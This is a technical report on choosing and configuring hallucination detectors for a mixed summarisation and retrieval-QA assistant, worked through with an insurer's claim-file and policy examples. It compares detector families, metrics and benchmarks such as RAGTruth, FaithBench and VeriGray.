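# Choosing hallucination detectors for LLM applications that mix summarisation and retrieval-augmented question answering

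## Summaries, retrieved answers and the detectors that check them

A large language model is a program that takes some text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many applications use one both to summarise documents and to answer questions from a collection of documents. In either job, the model can produce fluent sentences that the documents don't support. A hallucination detector is a second program that scores the output for this error, so the application can block doubtful text or send it to a person.

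### Where the text comes from

To get a summary, an application prompts a model (the generator) with a document (the source), an instruction and perhaps a word limit. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) distinguish extractive summaries, which copy the most important sentences, from abstractive ones, which rephrase them. Language models normally write abstractive summaries, which leave more room for false statements.

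Answering from documents takes an extra step, retrieval. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words and turned each chunk and each incoming question into a vector, a long list of numbers. A retriever picked the few chunks whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector, and a generator wrote an answer from the question and those chunks. They trained parts of the retriever and the generator jointly, but an application can also skip the training and paste the retrieved passages into the prompt of a general-purpose model. Either way, the retrieved passages are the source for the answer, even if they don't contain it.

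Take an insurer's assistant that does both jobs. It summarises claim files for the staff who handle claims, and it answers customers' questions from policy documents. One short claim file reads:

> Washing-machine hose burst on 3 March, kitchen floor damaged. Adjuster visited on 9 March and estimated repairs at £2,400. Decision on claim pending.

The assistant's summary misreports an estimate as an approval: "A burst hose damaged the kitchen floor on 3 March. The insurer has approved repairs of £2,400."

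A customer, meanwhile, asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe while the family is away. The retriever finds this passage:

> We cover water damage from burst pipes. We do not cover it if the home has been empty for more than 30 days in a row.

The assistant answers, "Yes, unless the home has been empty for more than 30 days in a row. You pay the first £250 yourself." The 30-day condition matches the passage, but the £250 appears nowhere in it.

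### Faithfulness and factuality

The £250 might be right. Perhaps another page of the policy, which the retriever missed, sets that amount. The answer would then be factual, because it is true, but unfaithful, because its source doesn't support it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for news summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One of their models, summarising an article about a London mayoral election, added the year 2016, which was correct but not in the article. However, human annotators found that more than 90% of the material their systems added from outside the article was wrong. Lewis and colleagues found that a retrieval system can also give correct answers that its sources don't contain. On one set of questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

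Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test detectors, judge both faithfulness and factuality by whether evidence supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. The evidence is the supplied document or retrieved passages for faithfulness, and knowledge of the world for factuality. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, test whether a statement c is faithful by whether an ordinary reader would affirm "According to the given doc, c is true". Both of the assistant's errors fail this test, and this report calls both hallucinations: the approval that the file contradicts and the £250 that the passage does not mention. Statements that rely on inference or background knowledge are harder to classify.

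### From score to verdict

In mathematical terms a detector is a function. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, a toolkit that runs many detectors through one interface, write it as

D(c, q, a) = (s, ŷ, E)

where c is the source, q the question and a the response. The output s is a score from 0 to 1, ŷ is a verdict, and E is optional evidence, such as the words that look wrong. A summary has no question, so q drops out or the instruction takes its place.

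A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Suppose a higher score means a hallucination is more likely, and the assistant's summary scores 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the summary, but one of 0.7 would not. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms, so developers usually set it using examples whose correct verdicts they already know.

### Three families of detector

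Some detectors compare the response with its source. An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or is neutral to it. The detector gives the model the claim file followed by a sentence of the summary, and turns a low probability of "follows" into a high suspicion score. A good model would put most of its probability on contradiction for the approval sentence, and on neutral for the £250 sentence when paired with the policy passage. An LLM judge makes the same comparison when prompted with the source, the response and an instruction to list every span that the source contradicts or does not support. An empty list counts as a pass. Both methods need only text, so they work with any generator.

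A different family ignores the question of support and measures how uncertain the generator was. At every step the generator assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, …, p_J are the probabilities of the J tokens it actually produced, then

−(1/J) × (log p₁ + … + log p_J)

is a simple uncertainty score, and it rises when the generator picked unlikely tokens. Entropy, a related measure, captures how widely the probability spread over all the candidates at a step. Both need the generator's token probabilities. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) describes these as commonly available from commercial APIs, the interfaces through which companies sell access to a model on their own servers. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes the supply as intermittent. A developer has to check with the provider in question.

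Agreement among repeated answers can replace the probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) runs the same prompt N more times with some randomness, then compares each sentence of the original response with each of the N new responses. In one variant, an entailment model gives the probability that a new response contradicts the sentence. In another, a language model is asked whether the new response supports the sentence, and "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything unclear as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the N responses. If four of five new summaries leave the claim undecided and one repeats the approval, the second variant gives the approval sentence four 1s and one 0, for a score of 0.8.

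The idea is that a generator repeats well-grounded statements consistently but changes invented ones from one response to the next. That often holds, but Belikova and Rykov rightly call consistency an indirect proxy for support. If the generator turns the estimate into an approval in every new summary, the sentence scores 0 even though the claim file contradicts it. The new responses also require N extra runs of the generator.

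Probes detect hallucinations from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces and passes to the next as the model processes text. To build a probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations, reduces them to a fixed number of features and trains a small classifier to tell hallucinated from faithful responses. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) traces the use of probes for hallucinations to Azaria and Mitchell, whose classifier on hidden activations separated true from false statements more accurately than output probabilities did.

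*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) proposes a detector that uses a model's activations. It restricts the detector to models whose internals the user can record, which excludes closed APIs that return only text or token probabilities. If the insurer accesses its generator through an API, it usually can't use probes on that generator's own activations.

A partial workaround is to use a stand-in model. Parchiev and colleagues ran responses written by other models through Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, and trained probes on its activations. The probes worked reasonably well. Stand-ins are much less promising for uncertainty methods. Parchiev and colleagues left those methods out of the test because a stand-in's uncertainty matches the original generator's poorly, and *SelfCheckGPT* had already reported weak results with stand-ins.

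### Measuring a detector

Suppose the insurer has staff check 1,000 of the assistant's responses by hand and finds 100 hallucinated ones, a base rate of 10%. A detector goes through the same responses:

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Faithful | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of faithful responses that it passes, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of the flags are false because there are nine times as many faithful responses as hallucinated ones, so wrongly flagging just 10% of them produces 90 false flags.

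F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 59% here. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, 85%. People use it because ordinary accuracy misleads when errors are rare. This detector gives the right verdict on 89% of the responses, while a program that flagged nothing would be right on 90%.

Some of these metrics depend heavily on the base rate. If 300 of 1,000 responses are hallucinated, the same detector's sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy don't change, but its precision rises to 77% and its F1 to 79%. F1 scores from datasets with different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

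AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. Suppose two hallucinated responses get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is good for comparing detectors, but the insurer still has to pick a threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't show where to set it.

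In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 uncertainty methods and probes by AUROC on 17 datasets and found that no family was consistently best. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the best of the 16 reached 0.80 on retrieval-augmented responses and 0.68 on news summaries. A language model assigned the labels, which may account for part of the gap.

### RAGTruth

Much of the evidence on detectors for summarisation and retrieval-augmented question answering comes from one dataset, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 17,790 responses from six generators to 2,965 inputs. The generators produced the hallucinations unprompted while doing ordinary tasks.

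| Task | Source | Responses | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Three retrieved passages on an everyday question | 5,934 | 29.1% |
| Data-to-text writing | A structured record of a restaurant or bar, with up to three customer reviews | 6,198 | 68.6% |
| Summarisation | A news article | 5,658 | 29.8% |

The generators, all from 2023, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of its 989 answers and the smallest Llama 2 in 510. An application's base rate depends heavily on its generator, so the insurer shouldn't expect the rates in the table.

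Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated spans in each response. They agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time, and on the spans 78.8% of the time. Each span has one of four labels. "Evident conflict" and "subtle conflict" mean the text contradicts the source, either openly or by shifting its meaning. "Evident baseless information" and "subtle baseless information" mean the text adds something the source doesn't contain. The assistant's sentence about approval would be a conflict, and its £250 figure would be baseless information. Niu and colleagues count additions as hallucinations even when they may be true, but give those spans an extra tag so that users with looser standards can exclude them.

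Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to detect hallucinations in RAGTruth. In the data-to-text task, it caught every hallucinated business overview, with a precision of 64.3%. About two thirds of the overviews are hallucinated, so a program that flagged all of them would do about as well. On summaries, GPT-4-turbo caught 97.6% of the hallucinated ones, but fewer than a third of its flags were correct. The insurer's assistant doesn't write business overviews, so the scores for answers and summaries matter most, and an average over all three tasks can make a detector look better than it is on those two.

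### Strategy and model

Choosing a detector means choosing both a detection strategy and a detector model, though product names often obscure this. The strategy is the procedure, such as judging the whole response at once, splitting it into claims and checking each one, or resampling and comparing. The model carries out the procedure and can be anything from a small classifier to a large language model. Both choices affect accuracy and the price of a check, which Thomas, Rosen and Vettrivel examined in a 2024 cost-effectiveness study.

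Niu and colleagues' early results cover both answers and summaries. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the detector model, replacing a single judging prompt with SelfCheckGPT raised F1 on answers from 30.8% to 43.7%, but on summaries only from 37.1% to 40.1%. Keeping the single prompt and switching to GPT-4-turbo raised F1 on summaries by more than ten points. These models are long out of date and the figures will not carry over to current ones, but the results show that a strategy that helps on one task can do little for the other.

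In a mixed application, a summary sentence may condense several parts of a long claim file, while an answer rests on a few passages and makes sense only next to its question. Summaries and answers may also differ in their typical errors. According to Si and colleagues, summaries tend to distort the source subtly, while retrieved answers tend to ignore the passages and conflict with them. RAGTruth only partly fits this pattern, because its answers contain far more baseless additions than conflicts.

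The model can matter even more than the strategy. Parchiev and colleagues trained two judges on RAGTruth, one built on ModernBERT, a compact text classifier, and the other on Qwen3-4B. The Qwen judge reached an AUROC of 0.94 on answers and 0.92 on summaries, while the ModernBERT judge fell from 0.80 on answers to 0.62 on summaries. An insurer that tested only on policy questions might choose the smaller model to save money, then rely on it to check claim summaries, where its performance is not far above chance.

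## What counts as a hallucination in a summary and in an answer

Suppose the assistant puts its unsupported £250 figure in both the claim summary and the answer about burst pipes. The summary should only report what is in the file, so the insurer should delete the figure there. In the answer, the figure may come from a policy page that the retriever missed, so the insurer should look for that page before deciding whether to delete it.

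### Complete and partial sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) describes a model's output as part of an exchange between a user and a system. In this scheme, a summary is the simplest case, with no user turns and one system turn. It has to make sense by itself. Its source is the whole document, whereas the passages retrieved for an answer may be incomplete, off-topic or contradictory.

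A question is answerable if the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer it. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses the term in this sense for an add-on that classifies questions as answerable or unanswerable. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a formal version. Passages are sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in them, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

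The burst-pipe passage is sufficient for the question about an empty home, but not for "How much will I have to pay myself?" If the retriever also returned an older edition of the policy with a 60-day limit, and neither passage had a date, the pair would be insufficient even for the first question, because nothing in them would show which limit applies.

The answer A' does not have to be true, so a passage with a wrong limit in it can still be sufficient. Answerability also doesn't determine whether a particular answer is faithful, because generators misread sufficient passages and also answer correctly without them. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 gave correct answers 35–62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. A strict faithfulness detector should still flag those answers.

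Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed *KnowHalu* to treat the two kinds of source differently. The detector breaks a response into smaller questions, looks up evidence for each and prompts a language model for a verdict. For answers, the evidence can come from a Wikipedia search, and the verdict is "correct", "incorrect" or "inconclusive". For summaries, anything inconclusive counts as incorrect. They reason that the document is a complete source, so a detail missing from it has no support, whereas a failed search leaves open the possibility that evidence exists elsewhere.

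That reasoning holds only if the judge is given the whole document. KnowHalu splits the document into pieces of fewer than 40 words and passes on the three closest to each question, so with a long claim file the judge may never receive the sentence that supports a detail. For answers, the third verdict, "inconclusive", suits a check on truth better than a check on faithfulness. If the insurer wants to know whether an answer agrees with the passages the assistant used, those passages are the complete source too, and any detail missing from them is unsupported. The "inconclusive" label is still useful for answers because it shows which ones are worth another search.

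### Hard cases

| Case | In a summary of the claim file | In an answer from policy passages |
|---|---|---|
| True statement that the source lacks | Hallucination | Hallucination, though the retriever may be at fault |
| False statement copied from the source | Faithful | Faithful |
| Reasonable inference | Faithful if it follows from the file | Faithful if it follows from the passages and the question |
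| Refusal | Failed task, not a hallucination | Faithful if the passages lack the answer, false if they contain it |
| Fragment such as "Yes, up to 30 days" | No clear meaning to check | Depends on the full statement it makes as a reply |
| Statement taken from the wrong place | Hallucination if it attaches a fact to the wrong person or event | Hallucination if the passage shows that it concerns something else |

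If the adjuster estimated £4,200 but mistyped it as £2,400, a summary that gives £2,400 is faithful even though the figure is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues use the same kind of "according to the document" test as Si and colleagues, and they leave the quality of the document to other checks. Under this rule, a true statement that contradicts the source is a hallucination. In an example from *FaithBench*, a benchmark of summaries (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a passage states that water has a smell, so "water is odorless" is a hallucination. A faithfulness detector therefore can't find typing errors in claim files or outdated clauses in policies, and the insurer has to look for those separately.

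It is harder to decide which inferences count as hallucinations. A summary can say that the adjuster came six days after the leak, because that follows from the dates in the file, and Rashkin and colleagues accept arithmetic like this. One of their borderline examples adds up the running times of three films to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, which works only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy. Praising the customer in a summary for reporting the leak promptly would be a guess, since the file has no reporting date. An answer can also draw on premises in the question. The assistant can say "No" to a customer who asks about six weeks away, because six weeks is 42 days and the passage excludes anything over 30 days.

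RAGTruth is inconsistent about inferences. Its annotation scheme counts "inferred details" as subtle baseless information, but the prompt Niu and colleagues gave to LLM judges allows anything inferred from the source. An insurer that copies the prompt should first decide which inferences it will accept and add examples to it.

Refusals are hard to check because they make a claim about the passages that no passage contains. Niu and colleagues told their generators to reply "Unable to answer based on given passages" when the information was missing. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) accepts either a refusal or a note that the data are insufficient, and rejects a direct answer that ignores the gap. A detector that searches for a supporting sentence will find none for a refusal and may raise a false alarm. Judging a refusal requires checking whether the question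 was answerable. "Your policy doesn't cover this" is a claim about the policy rather than a refusal, and the absence of a relevant passage alone doesn't support it.

Short answers need their question because they can leave out information that the question supplies. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". Annotators judge the full statement, with the name and the album filled in. Statements cut off from their context are common in test data. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered examples from 14 benchmarks and had a language model read each statement by itself. They discarded about 42% as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including "This is not considered overpopulation."

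The question also helps a detector catch answers that rest on the wrong passage. Suppose a customer asks about their home, but the retriever returns a clause about caravans with a 7-day limit, and the assistant replies, "Yes, unless it has been empty for more than 7 days in a row." The reply almost quotes the clause, but the clause doesn't support it as an answer about the customer's home. A detector that never receives the question will pass it. If the passage has lost its "Caravans" heading, a detector that does receive the question may pass it too, because nothing in the passage shows that it applies only to caravans.

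Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a related failure, in which the generator picks one of the names in the passages and gives an answer that is faithful to the passages but answers the wrong question. Some FaithBench passages combine two unrelated people in the same profession to induce a similar error in summaries, where the generator attributes one person's facts to the other.

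### Omission and irrelevance

A summary that leaves out "Decision on claim pending" may be a bad summary, but it isn't a hallucination, because the file supports everything it says. A faithfulness detector should pass it. The exception is an omission that changes what the remaining words claim. "Yes, your policy covers burst pipes while you're away" drops the 30-day condition, so it claims more than the passage supports. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) include a useful rule for such cases in their judge's prompt: a statement may be weaker or less certain than the document, but a stronger or more certain one counts as fabricated.

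An irrelevant answer is still faithful if the source supports it, but Zhang and colleagues call it a hallucination. One example is answering "European languages" when asked for the primary language in Barcelona. KnowHalu screens for such answers before it checks any facts. It prompts a language model to extract the requested detail from the answer, and rejects the answer if the model finds none. In one configuration, this step raised the share of hallucinated answers caught from 53% to 68% and lowered the share of correct answers passed from 72% to 70%.

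The gain was measured on a test set in which ChatGPT wrote the bad answers on instruction, including vague ones, so it tells us little about how often a real assistant is vague. The step, which KnowHalu skips for summaries, is worth copying for answers, but under its own label. With a single "hallucination" score, the insurer can't tell whether a reply is irrelevant and needs a better answer, or unsupported and needs evidence.

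### How annotators handle the grey area

Human annotators disagree about many of these cases, and two benchmarks have labels for this disagreement. FaithBench labels a hallucination "unwanted" if it contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported nor true. It uses "benign" for content that is clearly absent from the passage but that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports and a reader would accept. "Questionable" covers text that some people would call a hallucination and others wouldn't.

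Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.748 on the consistent and unwanted classes. It fell to 0.58 when they kept "questionable" as a third class and merged "benign" with consistent, even though most of the annotators were experts who had already discussed their disagreements.

The ranking of generators can change depending on which labels count as hallucinations. If only unwanted hallucinations count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of ten models. If all three labels count, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh. Much of the difference between Claude and the other models therefore came from material that a reader might welcome. The rates are so high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which existing detectors disagreed.

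"Benign" depends on what a reader finds acceptable, which is hard to apply consistently. Ding and colleagues offer a stricter definition in VeriGray, their own benchmark of summaries. Let D be the document, E outside knowledge about the world and s a sentence. The sentence is "out-dependent" if D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do:

D ⊭ s, and D ∪ E ⊨ s

In one of their examples, an article mentions Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters golf tournament. A reader who follows golf would see full support in the article, while another would have to look up what the jacket means. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for every out-dependent label, which makes the label much easier to audit than "benign". But the definition assumes that D and E never contradict each other, so it gives no guidance when an old policy document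 conflicts with current facts.

Of the 2,044 sentences in VeriGray, about 74% are faithful, 15% are unfaithful, 9% are out-dependent, and under 1% are ambiguous, meaning they have several readings with different verdicts. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, while 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. With a strong generator, the rule on outside knowledge can therefore affect more sentences than outright errors.

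Both benchmarks contain only summaries. Seo and colleagues looked at a wider mix of tasks and found a similar share of ambiguous examples. After their filtering, 9.1% of 1,749 examples were ambiguous and another 6.7% had the wrong label. The most common cause of ambiguity was a document with incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname where the statement gives a full name. About a tenth of the ambiguous cases involved numbers, such as whether "1000" is faithful to "1000.3". An insurer will often face this question and can settle it in advance with a rule on rounding.

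### When the judge already knows the answer

An LLM judge uses its own knowledge when checking a text, and this does the most harm when the text adds something true that the source lacks. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They added short descriptions to the names in correct news summaries, such as "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" (true) or "Belfast, a city in America" (false). Judges had to sort 1,336 summaries by whether they contained a true addition, a false addition or none.

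GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.46 across the three classes, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Qi and colleagues then examined 30 errors it made when prompted to think step by step, a prompt that had made it worse at spotting true additions. In 19 of the 30, GPT-4o detected no hallucination, either because it relied on its internal knowledge or because it treated the added words as coming from the article. When it retrieved evidence from the article and a knowledge base, it corrected 9 or 11 of those 19, depending on the method. In another 9 of the 30, it classified a true addition as false, which wouldn't affect the output of a strict detector because such a detector flags both.

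The sample is small, GPT-4o is an old model, and planted descriptions are easier to recognise as a pattern than natural errors. But VeriGray reports similar results with newer judges and unprompted errors. Ding and colleagues found that LLM judges, including GPT-5, mostly mistook out-dependent sentences for faithful ones, even when the prompt defined the class. The insurer should expect a judge to be most lenient towards additions that sound normal for the trade. A £250 excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) is a typical figure, so a judge may accept it even if nothing in the passages supports it.

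### Estimating truth instead of support

Fadeeva and colleagues think that detectors for retrieved answers should look for false statements, whether or not the passages support them. Their method, FRANQ, first estimates whether a claim c is faithful to the passages, then estimates its truth in a different way for each possibility:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

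FRANQ gets P(faithful) from a small model that compares texts. For long answers, it computes the second factor in the faithful branch from the probability that the generator gave to the claim's words with the passages in its prompt. For the unfaithful branch, it runs the same words through the generator again without the passages, to measure how likely they are based on the generator's training alone. For short answers, it mostly relies on agreement among repeated answers. A few hundred labelled claims are enough to turn these raw scores into usable probabilities.

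Suppose the £250 claim has a faithfulness score of 0.1, and its chance of being true is 0.9 if it is faithful and 0.4 if it is not. FRANQ gives it a score of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. A strict detector would use only the faithfulness score of 0.1.

The results are mixed. Fadeeva and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the precision of the flags averaged over all levels of recall. On long answers from a small Llama model, FRANQ scored 0.14 and the faithfulness estimate alone scored 0.075, so both were poor at finding false claims. With a larger Llama, a plain entropy score scored higher than FRANQ's main version. On short answers from the small model, FRANQ scored 0.631 and the best simple uncertainty method scored 0.629.

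FRANQ looked better when the researchers rewrote half of the retrieved passages to contain false facts, scoring 0.81 against 0.66 for the faithfulness estimate alone. But an estimate based on the generator's own knowledge, without the passages, scored 0.80. Relying on that knowledge works for trivia the generator has seen in training, but it's unlikely to work for the excess on one customer's insurance policy, which the generator has probably never seen.

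### Two policies and their instructions

Niu and colleagues chose strict faithfulness for RAGTruth because language models often get detailed facts wrong and their knowledge goes out of date. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of added material was wrong, which supports this choice, although the summarisers they tested are now very old. Strictness also makes a flag easy to verify, since staff only have to read the source.

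The case for allowing outside knowledge is that strict detectors flag a lot of harmless text, especially in answers. RAGTruth's annotators tagged 29% of the hallucinated spans in answers as possibly true (846 of 2,927), compared with 8% in summaries (175 of 2,072). Bao and colleagues add that users often value what a model adds from its own knowledge. A customer who asks about an excess may well want to know what the word means, even if the retrieved passage doesn't define it.

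For claim summaries, the insurer has little to gain from outside knowledge, and a strict instruction could read:

> List every statement in the summary that the claim file contradicts or does not support, even if you believe it is true. Accept rewording, simple arithmetic and wording weaker than the file's.

The second sentence matters. The prompts that Niu and colleagues used don't mention true additions, which leaves room for a judge to excuse them. A strict instruction for answers has to deal with the question and with refusals as well:

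> Read the answer as a reply to the question. List every statement that the passages contradict or do not support, including any that you believe to be true. If the assistant declines to answer, flag this only if the passages contain the answer.

A more permissive version for answers would add an exception:

> General knowledge that is missing from the passages is acceptable if the provided reference documents support it. Statements about this policy's cover, amounts, dates or conditions must be supported by the policy itself.

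Under the permissive version, a definition of "excess" passes if the insurer's glossary is among the reference documents, but the £250 must still be supported by a page of the policy. The judge is given reference documents so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. In VeriGray, giving GPT-5 retrieved web pages made its out-dependent labels considerably more precise, but didn't help it find more of the sentences that should have had that label. This exception seems a reasonable compromise for the insurer, though it requires a second lookup.

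The insurer has to label its test examples according to whichever policy it picks. RAGTruth by default counts added information as a hallucination even if it is true. FaithBench counts only unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated when scoring detectors. A detector that flags a harmless added definition would therefore be marked correct on RAGTruth but wrong on FaithBench.

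## Checking the whole response, each sentence or each claim

The assistant's summary of the claim file has one accurate sentence and one false one. A detector can give both sentences one verdict or check each separately, and it can compare them with the whole file or with one line at a time. To check an answer, it may also need the customer's question. Each of these choices can change the verdict even when the detector model stays the same.

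### One verdict for the whole response

Lynx (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) is an LLM judge that checks the whole response in a single pass. Its maker, Patronus AI, recommends a prompt with slots for a question, a document and an answer. The prompt requires that the answer not contradict the document or add anything to it. Lynx outputs its reasoning, followed by PASS or FAIL. To check a claim summary, the insurer would put the claim file in the document slot, the summary in the answer slot and the instruction to summarise in the question slot.

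HHEM, a small classifier from the software company Vectara, takes only a source and a response. It returns a score from 0 to 1, where a high score means the response is probably faithful. In an example from Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the source describes the plot of the film *Boyhood*, and the summary adds the names of its director and writers. An older version of HHEM gave the pair 0.98, but HHEM-2.1 gives it 0.26, so a threshold of 0.5 would now flag it.

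Both detectors process the whole response at once, so they can use earlier sentences to work out what "he" or "this estimate" refers to. But a single score can stay high when only a small part of the response is wrong. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) ran HHEM on HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote hallucinated answers and summaries on request. HHEM caught 67% of the hallucinated answers but only 32% of the hallucinated summaries. Their explanation is that most sentences in those summaries were correct, which kept the overall score high.

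They then cut each summary into segments, looked up the matching source text for each, and flagged the summary if any segment scored low. Sensitivity rose to about 54%, but specificity fell from 79% to 69%. For answers, which were already short, adding a similar lookup procedure to HHEM lowered sensitivity from 67% to 54%.

### Pairs of sentences

Entailment models have particular trouble with long texts because most were trained on pairs of single sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an entailment model assigned a probability of 0.91 that a document supported a three-sentence summary, although the document did not support the third sentence.

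Their remedy is to split both texts into sentences and run the model on every pair. If Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, the score is

(1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

For each summary sentence, the detector keeps the highest support score from anywhere in the source, then averages these scores. In the example, the scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence was easy to identify, and the average was 0.67.

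With made-up but plausible probabilities, the insurer's summary would come out like this:

| Line of the claim file | "A burst hose damaged the kitchen floor on 3 March." | "The insurer has approved repairs of £2,400." |
|---|---|---|
| Washing-machine hose burst on 3 March, kitchen floor damaged. | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Adjuster visited on 9 March and estimated repairs at £2,400. | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Decision on claim pending. | 0.01 | 0.01 |
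| Highest value | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The average is 0.53, low enough to raise suspicion. If the same false sentence appeared with nine good ones, each scoring 0.95, the average would be 0.87 and the summary would probably pass. Taking the lowest score would give 0.10 in both cases, but then the whole summary fails if the entailment model mistakenly gives one faithful sentence a low score.

Laban and colleagues also trained a version that uses all the probabilities for each summary sentence, because the highest one may be wrong. Its balanced accuracy on six sets of news summaries was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simple version.

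The benefit of splitting depends on the detector model. With an entailment model trained only on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, the simple version's balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. With a model also trained on the VitaminC dataset, balanced accuracy was 72.1% with or without splitting.

Comparing sentence pairs also fails when a summary sentence combines facts from different source sentences. "The adjuster estimated repairs at £2,400 six days after the hose burst" is faithful, but it takes two lines of the file to support it. Laban and colleagues tried using blocks of two source sentences, which worked about as well as single sentences or slightly better. Such blocks can't help if the two facts are pages apart.

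### Sentences against whole documents

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) describes a detector that splits the response but leaves the source in larger pieces. It checks each sentence c against each document Dⱼ and returns 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. With several documents, the verdict on the sentence is

maxⱼ M(Dⱼ, c)

so one supporting document is enough. That suits retrieval, where most passages say nothing about any given sentence. It is risky when passages disagree. If the retriever returns both the current policy, with its 30-day limit, and an old edition with a 60-day limit, an answer that gives 60 days will pass.

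Tang and colleagues trained small models to combine evidence from different sentences. They had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim needed two sentences to support it. Removing one of the two usually meant the document no longer supported the claim. The training data included about 14,000 synthetic examples of this and a related kind, plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Their best model averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4.

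The method assumes that a single document can support each sentence and that each sentence makes sense by itself. Developers can relax the first assumption by joining several documents into one. The second causes more problems in long responses.

### Claims

A sentence can mix true and false statements, so some detectors break it down further. Es, James and colleagues (2023) do this in *Ragas*, a toolkit for evaluating retrieval-augmented generation. One prompt gives a language model the question and the answer and asks for one or more short statements from each sentence. Another gives it the source and the statements, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on each. The score is

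F = supported statements / all statements

Applied to the claim summary, the extraction step might return four statements:

- A hose burst on 3 March.
- The burst damaged the kitchen floor.
- The insurer has approved repairs.
- The repairs come to £2,400.

A judge that accepts the last statement because of the estimate would reject only the approval, and F would be 3/4. If the extraction step had kept "The insurer has approved repairs of £2,400" as one statement, F would be 2/3. The score therefore depends on how finely the language model divides the text. It also depends on length, since the same error in a summary with 20 statements gives 19/20. An insurer that wants to catch single errors should flag anything below 1. It also needs a rule for refusals, which may yield no statements and leave F as 0/0.

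Es and colleagues tested the Ragas score on 50 questions about Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page and once without it, and annotators chose the more faithful answer. The Ragas score matched their choice 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT was asked to rate each answer from 0 to 10. Telling an answer written with the page from one written without it is much easier than finding one wrong detail in an otherwise faithful answer.

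Tang and colleagues found less benefit from splitting sentences into claims. It raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered that of their own best model by 1.4. Sentences typically contained two to four claims, so checking each claim took two to four times as many checks. This may still be worthwhile if staff need to know which part of a sentence is wrong.

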